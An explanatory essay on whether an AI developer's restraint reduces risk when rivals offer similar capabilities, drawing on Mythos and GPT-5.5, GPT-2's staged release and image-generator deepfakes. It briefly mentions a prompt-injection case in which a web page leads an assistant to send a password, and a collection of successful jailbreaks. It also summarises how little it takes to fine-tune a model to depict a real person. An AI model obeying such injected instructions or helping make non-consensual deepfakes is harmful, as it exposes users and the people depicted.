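# Does one AI developer's restraint reduce risk when competitors offer the same capability?

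## What it would mean for one company's restraint to work

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes delay, withhold or stop building a capability because of its risks, or restrict it, for example to a few chosen customers. Such a choice is restraint if no law requires it. Whether restraint reduces risk is harder to determine because every developer has competitors, and one of them may soon offer much the same capability to the general public.

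For example, in spring 2026 the American company Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model was unusually good at attacking software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then ran its cyberattack tests on GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 performed on a par with Mythos, did slightly better on isolated expert-level tasks, and became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company. On 30 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available.

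People draw opposite lessons from such episodes. On one view, restraint gives the people who will have to defend against the capability some weeks or months to prepare, and sets standards by showing other companies, and perhaps legislators, that holding back is possible. On the other view, those who wanted the product get it from another supplier, quite possibly a less careful one, and the company that held back loses customers without reducing the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Both views can be right about the same decision, for different users or at different times.

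### Kinds of risk and kinds of release

Misuse risk is the risk of harm from someone who deliberately uses a system for a bad purpose, such as a fraudster who clones a voice. Accident risk is the risk of harm to users or third parties when the user meant no harm but the system fails or an outsider manipulates it. If an AI assistant sends a password to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do so, that counts as an accident even though someone wrote the instruction with bad intent, because the distinction depends on the user's intent.

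A developer can do more than choose whether to sell a product. It can add safeguards that make a released product harder to misuse or less likely to fail, such as refusals, identity checks, monitoring and steps at which the user must confirm an action. It can use a staged release, gradually offering the model to more people or in larger versions while watching for harm. Many companies have also published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then require. Each company chooses these measures for itself, whereas a common rule binds every competing developer.

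Releasing an open-weight model is the opposite of restraint, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. This suggests that a leading company can expect its restraint to keep a capability scarce for less than a year, at least for general abilities.

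The view that restraint only changes the supplier can be stated in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes how to estimate it by comparing the product with existing technology and defences, and allowing for how those defences would change in response. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get elsewhere, easily and at low cost. If so, a company that withholds such a model would protect hardly anyone.

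That is sound up to a point, but much depends on which baseline "already" refers to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines in use, including human performance, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Using competitors' models as the baseline can let risk build up across releases. If ten successive releases are each 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous product then on the market, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, yet the tenth product is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this sort of exponential growth and argues that developers should never compare a model only with other available models. Not all companies have taken this advice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),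 Google DeepMind's framework lets a comparison with competitors help justify a release.

### When users go elsewhere

Displacement is the movement of users, good or bad, from a product that its developer holds back to another supplier's version. The simple algebraic model below gives a first answer to how much displacement would cancel the benefit of restraint. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented.

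Suppose that a product, once released, would have *U* uses, and that each use does harm at a rate *a*. Release then causes *U* × *a* harms. If the developer withholds the product, a share *d* of those uses goes to a rival whose harm rate is *b*, and the rest do not happen at all. Withholding therefore causes *U* × *d* × *b* harms, and the change in total harm is

*U*(*d* × *b* − *a*).

Restraint helps only if *d* is smaller than *a*/*b*. If there are 100 million uses, and the harm rate is 1 per million for the careful developer and 5 per million for the rival, release would cause 100 harms. The break-even value of *d* is one fifth.

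| Share of uses that move to the rival | Uses at the rival | Harms at the rival | Change compared with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 50 | 50 fewer |
| 20% | 20 million | 100 | none |
| 50% | 50 million | 250 | 150 more |

So even if someone else will sell the capability anyway, restraint is not necessarily useless, let alone harmful. It can increase harm only if the rival is less careful. If the rival is equally careful, *a*/*b* equals 1, and restraint reduces harm unless every use moves to the rival.

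A company's case for withholding a product gets weaker as the product gets safer. If the developer improves its safeguards enough to halve its own harm rate, the break-even share falls from 20% to 10%. The best argument for release is that a well-guarded product takes customers from badly guarded ones. In the last row of the table, releasing the product prevents 150 harms.

The model leaves out a lot. The uses that never happen would presumably have had some value. The rival's harm rate could also change, since 50 million new uses would bring it more money, which it may or may not spend on safeguards. And *d* changes over time, because it is zero until a rival has something comparable to sell.

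### Users who look for the weakest supplier

The calculation also treats all uses alike. Ordinary users choose an AI product for its price or quality, or because their employer already pays for it, and seldom know much about its safeguards. If the product is unavailable, some of them switch to a rival's and others do without. For accident risk, *d* therefore depends on ordinary market behavior, and *b* is roughly the average harm rate among the rivals people switch to.

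Deliberate misusers choose differently, because they see a safeguard as a defect. They can try several suppliers and settle on whichever refuses least, so one permissive supplier is enough. Market-wide averages don't show how they behave. If 1,000 of the 100 million uses were attempts at fraud and all of them moved to other suppliers, only one use in 100,000 across the market would have moved.

The effect of one company's restraint on determined misusers, such as fraudsters, depends mainly on how long the capability stays unavailable elsewhere. If a less careful supplier already offers it, fraudsters would prefer that supplier even if the careful company also sold the capability, so restraint does little to stop them or to drive them there. If nobody else has the capability, the company's decision makes nearly all the difference. The effect of restraint on accidents depends mainly on market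 shares.

Bengio and colleagues observe that when a website hosting open-weight models takes one down, this significantly hinders many casual offenders, though motivated ones can still find a copy. Casual misusers tend to use whatever is easy to find, so restraint by a popular supplier might prevent much of their misuse even after obscure alternatives exist. The benefit depends on who does the harm. Large numbers of casual misusers can do most of the damage with fake images, but an attack on a power grid needs only one competent group.

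The careful supplier's safeguards may also fail. Bengio and colleagues mention an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model break its company's rules. The harm rate *a* is never zero, and for skilled misusers it may be closer to *b* than the company publicly suggests.

### One abstention among several developers

With more than one rival, a further difficulty arises, and it would arise even if no developer cared about money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants only the common good and acts if the step seems beneficial, but each makes errors in judging it. If the step is harmful, most members will see this, but the one who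 most overestimates its value may go ahead, and one member acting is enough to cause the harm. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not.

The mathematics is short. If each of *N* members has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging the step to be good, the probability that at least one takes it is

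1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one example, a single agent would wrongly decide to take a harmful step about 16% of the time. With four such agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous capability, independently of one another. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one developer commits to abstaining, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The reduction is only eight percentage points because one developer's restraint prevents a release only when all the others abstain too. With twenty developers, the reduction would be about 0.3 percentage points.

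These figures depend on the assumption that the developers decide independently, so they do not prove that lone restraint is futile. If the first company's example makes the remaining four more cautious, so that each releases with probability 0.1, the chance of a release drops to 34%. If they instead see an empty market and become more eager, each releasing with probability 0.3, the chance rises to 76%, higher than if the first company had never held back. The company's influence on the others matters far more than its own abstention, and the formula cannot show whether that influence will make them more cautious or more eager.

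The model is also an imperfect fit for AI products because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. A release with identity checks and monitoring is a different step from publishing open weights. The curse is worse when nobody can undo the step, as with an open-weight release.

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members of a group where anyone can act alone should become less ready to do so. They can pool their information, or submit to a vote or an existing institution. They can also discount their own optimism, because if everyone else is holding back, they are probably the ones who are mistaken. In a worked example with standard assumptions about error, a lone agent would act whenever it put the value of the step above zero, but two agents should act only above 0.54, and four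 only above 1. A precedent for the collective approach dates from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broadly agreed guidelines that came close to a common rule.

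Two papers criticise the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity, since dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such. This second objection is correct about ideal reasoners, and Bostrom and colleagues say much the same, but they doubt that people can do the necessary calculations. The first objection is stronger, and it is a reason not to treat every lone release as a mistake. It is weaker when a release cannot be reversed, because past successes with reversible experiments are weak evidence about irreversible ones.

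### What a head start is worth

If others will probably offer a capability eventually, the benefit of restraint lies mostly in the head start, the time between a developer's decision to hold the capability back and the day someone else makes a comparable one available. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives the fullest account of how to use this time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She argues that trying to keep a fixed capability out of bad hands forever would therefore require increasingly intrusive measures and would still fail. She calls the period before the capability spreads an adaptation buffer,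 a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

The gain has two parts, harm postponed and harm prevented, which another example with invented figures helps separate. Suppose a capability causes 100 harms a month once it is widely available and defenders are unprepared, and six months of work on defences reduces this to 20 a month. The example covers harms over three years.

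- With no head start, defenders do their six months of work while the harm is going on. The total is 1,200.
- With a head start of six months that nobody uses, the bad half-year comes anyway, only later. The total is 1,080, and the 120 harms saved have merely moved beyond the end of the count.
- With the same head start and the work done in time, the bad half-year never comes. The total is 600.

Preparation thus accounts for 480 of the 600 harms avoided. A head start of one month, used just as diligently, would avoid only 100.

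Much depends on people other than the developer. Toner suggests that they might teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, build defensive tools with the newest models before attackers have them, screen orders for synthetic DNA and invest in vaccines. Some of these measures require access to the capability itself, which is a reason to restrict it to defenders rather than withhold it from everyone. Others require only a warning, which defenders don't get if a developer holds a model back silently. When OpenAI held back a voice-cloning model, its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) advised, among other things, phasing out the use of voices to authenticate bank customers.

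Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it hinders good uses along with bad ones. They therefore urge more effort to reduce the harm that follows from a given degree of spread. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm, though a few, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature.

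Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. A new technique might make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the interval without notice. Repairs might take longer than the interval lasts, or several threats might arrive together. She also confines the argument to misuse, and does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control. Delay works somewhat differently for accident risk, because the developer itself can use the time to repair its product. Those repairs do not protect anyone who has meanwhile adopted a rival's unrepaired product.

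### Five questions for each case

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had decided differently, so estimates of the quantities in these calculations will rarely be precise. A product's history can still show which quantities were large. AI companies have held back or limited systems that write text, generate images, clone voices, operate a web browser and find flaws in software, and the same five questions apply to each.

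1. What did the company hold back, and why? Fear of misuse and fear of accidents call for different evidence, and a company that cites either may also have had commercial reasons to wait.
2. How soon did someone else offer a comparable capability? The answer gives the length of the head start, and an open-weight release ends it for good.
3. Where did users go? Those who did without count in favour of restraint. Those who moved count against it only if their new supplier was less careful, and determined misusers need separate treatment.
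4. What did anyone do with the time? Repairs, warnings and new defences turn postponed harm into prevented harm.
5. Did rivals or lawmakers follow? If several competitors adopted the same limit, or a legislature made it a common rule, one company's decision may have done far more than its own share of the market would suggest.

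## GPT-2 and its copies, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. AI researchers normally put a trained model online with its paper so that others can check the work and build on it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could often continue in coherent English for a page or more, though it made odd mistakes, such as sometimes describing fires burning under water.

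OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code because people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million parameters, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give researchers time to discuss what such models would mean.

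In May OpenAI began calling the approach "staged release". It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under a legal agreement. Other researchers had to wait, and some of them began making their own copies.

### Grover and the argument for release

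In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model with the same design and maximum size as GPT-2. They had built it to write fake news from a headline and the name of a website. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to rate how trustworthy articles seemed, on a scale of 1 to 3. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions of them averaged 2.42. Training the largest Grover cost about $25,000 and collecting the news articles cost another $10,000, amounts the team thought real propagandists could easily afford.

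"Defending Against Neural Fake News," the 2019 paper that introduced the text generator Grover, concluded that withholding generators would leave defenders with little recourse. The researchers trained several models to distinguish Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples of Grover's articles. The best existing model was right 73% of the time and a detector built from Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such generators usually exclude the least likely words, and the researchers suspected that a model similar to the generator is best at detecting where that cutoff falls.

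The 92% accuracy depends on having thousands of examples from the same generator the adversary uses. With only 16 to 256 such examples, plus articles from a weaker Grover, accuracy was about 78%. Later that year, OpenAI's account of the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reported a result that partly contradicts Grover's. A detector built on RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, did better than one of equal capacity built on GPT-2. If that holds generally, defenders mainly need samples of a generator's output, which a developer can publish without releasing the generator. OpenAI had published such samples in May for all four sizes of GPT-2.

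At first, the Grover team only partly followed their own argument. They published the training code and the detectors, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email. Lawfare attributes this partly to OpenAI's reasoning. Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, gives a less flattering account. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that immediate publication might "rub people the wrong way", and that he vetted applicants by searching for their names on Google. In September the team released the largest Grover to everyone, arguing that similar models were by then available.

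### Connor Leahy changes his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent much of that spring training a model the size of the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he reports spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google gave him free use of the main computing power, which he valued at around $43,000. In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

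The next day, Leahy had an hour-long call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. They discussed how governments and propagandists might use such a model. Leahy came away better informed but still inclined to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in California that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that publishing this model would probably do little direct harm. He worried about the precedent, because much more dangerous systems would come later and their developers would need to be able to delay a release without others rushing ahead.

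This persuaded Leahy, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release his model. He explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that GPT-2 itself was not the main issue, and that researchers needed to agree on safety norms before anyone built a system that could do serious harm. He argued that researchers should be able to delay a release for further evaluation without fearing ridicule or damage to their careers, because otherwise there would be a race to the bottom on safety. He still stood by most of his earlier arguments for publishing GPT-2.

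This is direct evidence that one developer's restraint can persuade a would-be rival when the developer is willing to explain it, but little was at stake in this case. Leahy's copy was poor. *Addendum* gives its scores on three standard tests of predicting text, where lower is better, and on one of them it scored 109 against GPT-2's 8.6. Leahy thought it was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, although it might have saved someone some work in training a better model. He accepted that his decision was mostly symbolic.

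OpenAI's secrecy had also helped to provoke the attempt. Leahy told Shevlane that the secrecy had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary". He later co-founded EleutherAI, which first set out to replicate GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, according to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*.

### OpenGPT-2 ends the head start

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 20 August it noted that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one. On tests of predicting text, it generally did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

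Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training their model cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again donated. They had adapted Grover's published code. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy. Since two master's students with no experience of language modelling had managed it, they reasoned, many other people could too. They also repeated Zellers's point that large models were the best available means of detecting generated text.

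Their first argument, about marginal risk, is only partly convincing. A government or a well-funded propaganda outfit could certainly have done what they did. A professional spammer might have lacked the patience or the $50,000 worth of computing power, and a free download removes both obstacles. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to hinder mainly people of low or moderate skill. But the cost may have been a smaller obstacle than it appeared, since Gokaslan told Shevlane that anyone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

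Google's cloud service gave computing power to the Grover team, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce, a software company that published a comparable model called CTRL in September. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted to show that its chips were the easiest way to train large language models, while its competitor Nvidia was trying to show the same of its own. After the publicity about Leahy, Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. So while OpenAI held back its model, Google gained from the copying, even though it sold no text generator of its own.

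The head start had lasted six months and eight days. Shevlane puts it at four to seven months, allowing for uncertainty about which model counts as comparable, and calls the staged release a partial success. The episode fits the unilateralist's curse rather well, since several groups had the model and withheld it, but only one had to publish for it to become public. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

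### What OpenAI did with the nine months

OpenAI and its partners used the time mostly for research. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University studied whether people believe what GPT-2 writes. They had it continue a real *New York Times* story, then showed people the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for the real articles.

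Hand-picking makes a model's output look better than it usually is, so Kreps and McCain then repeated the study with a program that screened the output automatically. OpenAI reported average credibility scores, out of 10, of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. The full model's output was barely more credible than that of the 774-million model, which was already public, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model.

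The results on detection were mixed. A simple program using the frequency of words and word pairs distinguished the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 74% for the largest model when that model's word choice was unrestricted. The RoBERTa detector reached about 95% on the largest model. Even at that accuracy, most accusations would be false if machine-written text were rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 articles are synthetic and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 synthetic articles and 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations are false. OpenAI thought that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, and advised platforms to look also at other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

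OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Its staff found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI had hoped to reduce misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues attributed these people's interest to the media attention that followed the company's announcement.

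The lack of activity on forums is weak evidence about governments and skilled criminals, as OpenAI acknowledged, and about the full model, which was not publicly available for most of the period. The Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and getting consistent propaganda for each ideology. The search does suggest that few unskilled people were eager for a machine that wrote plausible but unreliable prose. If so, there was little harm for the delay to prevent.

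### Was the danger exaggerated?

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. On one standard test, GPT-2 had improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better), and Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that this was apparently what made it dangerous. Journalists had also been able to try the model before most scientists could, which added to the hostility.

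Shevlane thinks GPT-2's methods were ordinary but the quality of its writing was new. He also explains that the accusation of hype was hard to avoid, because a laboratory that calls its model unusually dangerous is also calling it unusually good, and university researchers already felt that companies took too much of the credit for shared advances. The press made matters worse by overstating OpenAI's warning. OpenAI had written of "concerns about malicious applications", but by November The Next Web could run the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) and expect readers to recognise the stronger phrase.

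OpenAI answered that researchers would sooner or later need norms for publishing risky work, and that it was better to start practising early. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision on similar grounds. Solaiman and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, conceded that the danger from less skilled misusers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the episode in an essay quoted at length in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compares it to trading in financial markets, where one can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. He adds that this becomes a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

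The critics seem to have been right about GPT-2 itself, but whether the experiment was worthwhile depends more on what other developers learned from it.

### Who followed, and what a copy costs now

Several companies held back their own models. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, said it would not release a larger GPT-2 until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a medium-sized version of its text generator, although it thought the risk of fake news was overstated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the model. In early 2020, Google and Microsoft also withheld large language models.

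Few of them seem to have acted out of fear of the technology. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to OpenAI to go first, and AI21 cited respect for colleagues. An OpenAI employee thought that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI's example did influence these companies, but courtesy and concern about bad publicity might not hold back a company with a lot of money at stake. Shevlane adds that companies can order their staff not to publish, whereas universities, which contribute to most papers in the field, have little power to do so.

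Researchers continued to recommend staged release after GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release. It also suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported bad results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend the method, but that it can easily fail. When Stability AI tried it with an image generator in 2022, the model's parameters leaked 12 days after the company first offered access. Before formal safety frameworks existed, OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 differently, by letting customers use the model over the internet without downloading it.

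Copying GPT-2 has become much cheaper since 2019. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how to train the smallest version, which OpenAI never withheld, on a rented server using software by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. More recently, a hobbyist reported in Hack Club's *GPT-2 124M Reproduction* training the same model on two gaming graphics cards in about seven hours. The full GPT-2 has twelve times as many parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take roughly twelve times the computation, or about $240 at 2024 prices. A good copy would probably need more text and cost several times that, which is still a tiny fraction of the $50,000 that Gokaslan and Cohen reported in 2019. Hardly anyone now has a practical reason to make one, since much larger models are free to download.

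## Image generators and sexual deepfakes, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI found little sign that anyone was misusing GPT-2, but people soon used image generators to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of real people who had not consented. Image generators turn a written description into a picture. In 2022 four developers had good ones, and each released its own in a different way.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and gave access first to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, and asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images, and that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images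 broke the rules. That is about 450 violations at most, though invited testers probably behave better than the general public would.

Google announced its own generator, Imagen, in late May, but Google Research did not release the code or a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse as one reason. In November Google added Imagen to an experimental app, but only for a few narrow kinds of request.

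Midjourney, a start-up, opened its generator to everyone in late July. Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* found few protections beyond a list of blocked words and a request not to make offensive or adult images. Midjourney was also cheaper than OpenAI, at 5 cents a request ($10 for 200) compared with 13 cents ($15 for 115), according to The Decoder's *Midjourney*.

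Another start-up, Stability AI, first offered its Stable Diffusion generator to just over a thousand researchers. On 22 August it published the model's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Who could use the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 | About 200 invited people |
| Late May | Google announces Imagen | Nobody outside Google |
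| 20 July | OpenAI starts a paid beta | One million people from the waiting list, over several weeks |
| Late July | Midjourney opens its beta | Anyone, on Midjourney's servers |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion | Anyone with a good enough graphics card |
| 28 September | OpenAI ends the waiting list | Anyone, on OpenAI's servers |

OpenAI's head start was 138 days (about four and a half months) if it ended with the release of Stable Diffusion. The head start was just under four months if Midjourney counts as comparable, though The Decoder still rated DALL-E 2 well ahead of Midjourney in July. Google's head start was three months.

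### OpenAI relaxes its rules

OpenAI loosened its limits on faces in two steps. In early summer it let testers make and share realistic faces of people who did not exist. It had blocked faces because it feared fraud using fake pictures of celebrities and politicians, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* attributes the change to two new safety measures. In July the company still rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

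Around 19 September OpenAI began letting DALL-E users upload and edit photographs of real faces. In an email quoted by Gizmodo, it said that users missed being able to try outfits and hairstyles on themselves, that a reconstructive surgeon had used DALL-E to show patients possible results, and that filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. It added that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, violent and political content. Nine days later OpenAI dropped the waiting list, saying in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that experience with real users had made its safety systems good enough for wider access. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

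None of these statements mentions a competitor. The timing suggests that competition played some part, since OpenAI allowed users to edit real faces four weeks after Stable Diffusion became free to download, and ended its waiting list 37 days after that release. But OpenAI had been widening access since May and might have made both changes anyway. It also kept its filters against sexual images, the limit that mattered most for sexual deepfakes.

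OpenAI used the head start mainly to improve DALL-E's filters. These reduce the harm done with DALL-E but do not protect a woman whose photographs someone puts into a different program, so in that respect the months of delay did little for the likely victims.

### Stability AI's case for openness

Stability AI wanted as many people as possible to have its model, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a tool for "empowering billions of people to create stunning art". *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) pointed out that people could run the whole model on their own computers and use it commercially. They did not need a company's permission for each picture, and programmers could adapt the model to purposes its developer had not thought of. Openness also lets outsiders examine a model for faults, a benefit Google Research acknowledged even as it kept Imagen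 closed.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two measures against misuse. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter, switched on by default, removed undesirable images. Users could "readily" adjust the filter's settings.

Four days before Stable Diffusion's public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures and that the plan to release it had caused controversy. A licence mostly restrains people who already meant to behave well, and users can turn off a filter that runs on their own computer. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) add in *Deepfakes on Demand* that it is hard for the developer of an open model to rule out deepfakes, because users can train the model further on pictures of anyone they like.

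The critics were right about the safeguards. That does not settle whether the benefits to everyone else were worth the harm, but Stability AI could have offered most people an image-generation service without publishing the weights. Publishing them added privacy, low cost and freedom to modify the model, which are valuable to both artists and abusers.

### Counting downloadable deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many people used that freedom. They studied "variants", versions of a published model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Most were made with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. To make a variant that reliably depicts a particular person, a user needs as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

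The researchers listed all 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" by their makers on Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models. People had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Many of the subjects were not famous. More than 1,000 variants had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

In a second count, the team hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. They judged from the variants' names and descriptions that 2,083 were made to depict real people, and 96% of these depicted women.

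These are counts of tools, and the number of sexual images people made with them is unknown. One download might produce thousands of pictures or none, and the researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to hide what their models were for. The counts also leave out anything people shared privately.

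Monthly uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, when the start-up Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for depicting real people. The increase suggests that Flux added meaningfully to what abusers already had, even though Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. However, cheaper training methods were spreading at the same time, and the study cannot separate the two causes.

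Websites that distribute models can limit misuse even when developers don't. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse imagery, and the researchers found no model variants there for realistic depictions of minors. They found nearly 1,900 deepfake variants on Civitai and about 200 on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid publishing content about people without their consent.

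### Images of children

The best regular figures on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, which was 14% more than the year before, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). The number of videos rose more than 260-fold, and analysts placed 65% of them in their most extreme category.

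Reports containing realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, a faster increase than in the number of images, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover a single picture or a large collection. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds in 2025, of which about 0.16% contained realistic AI material.

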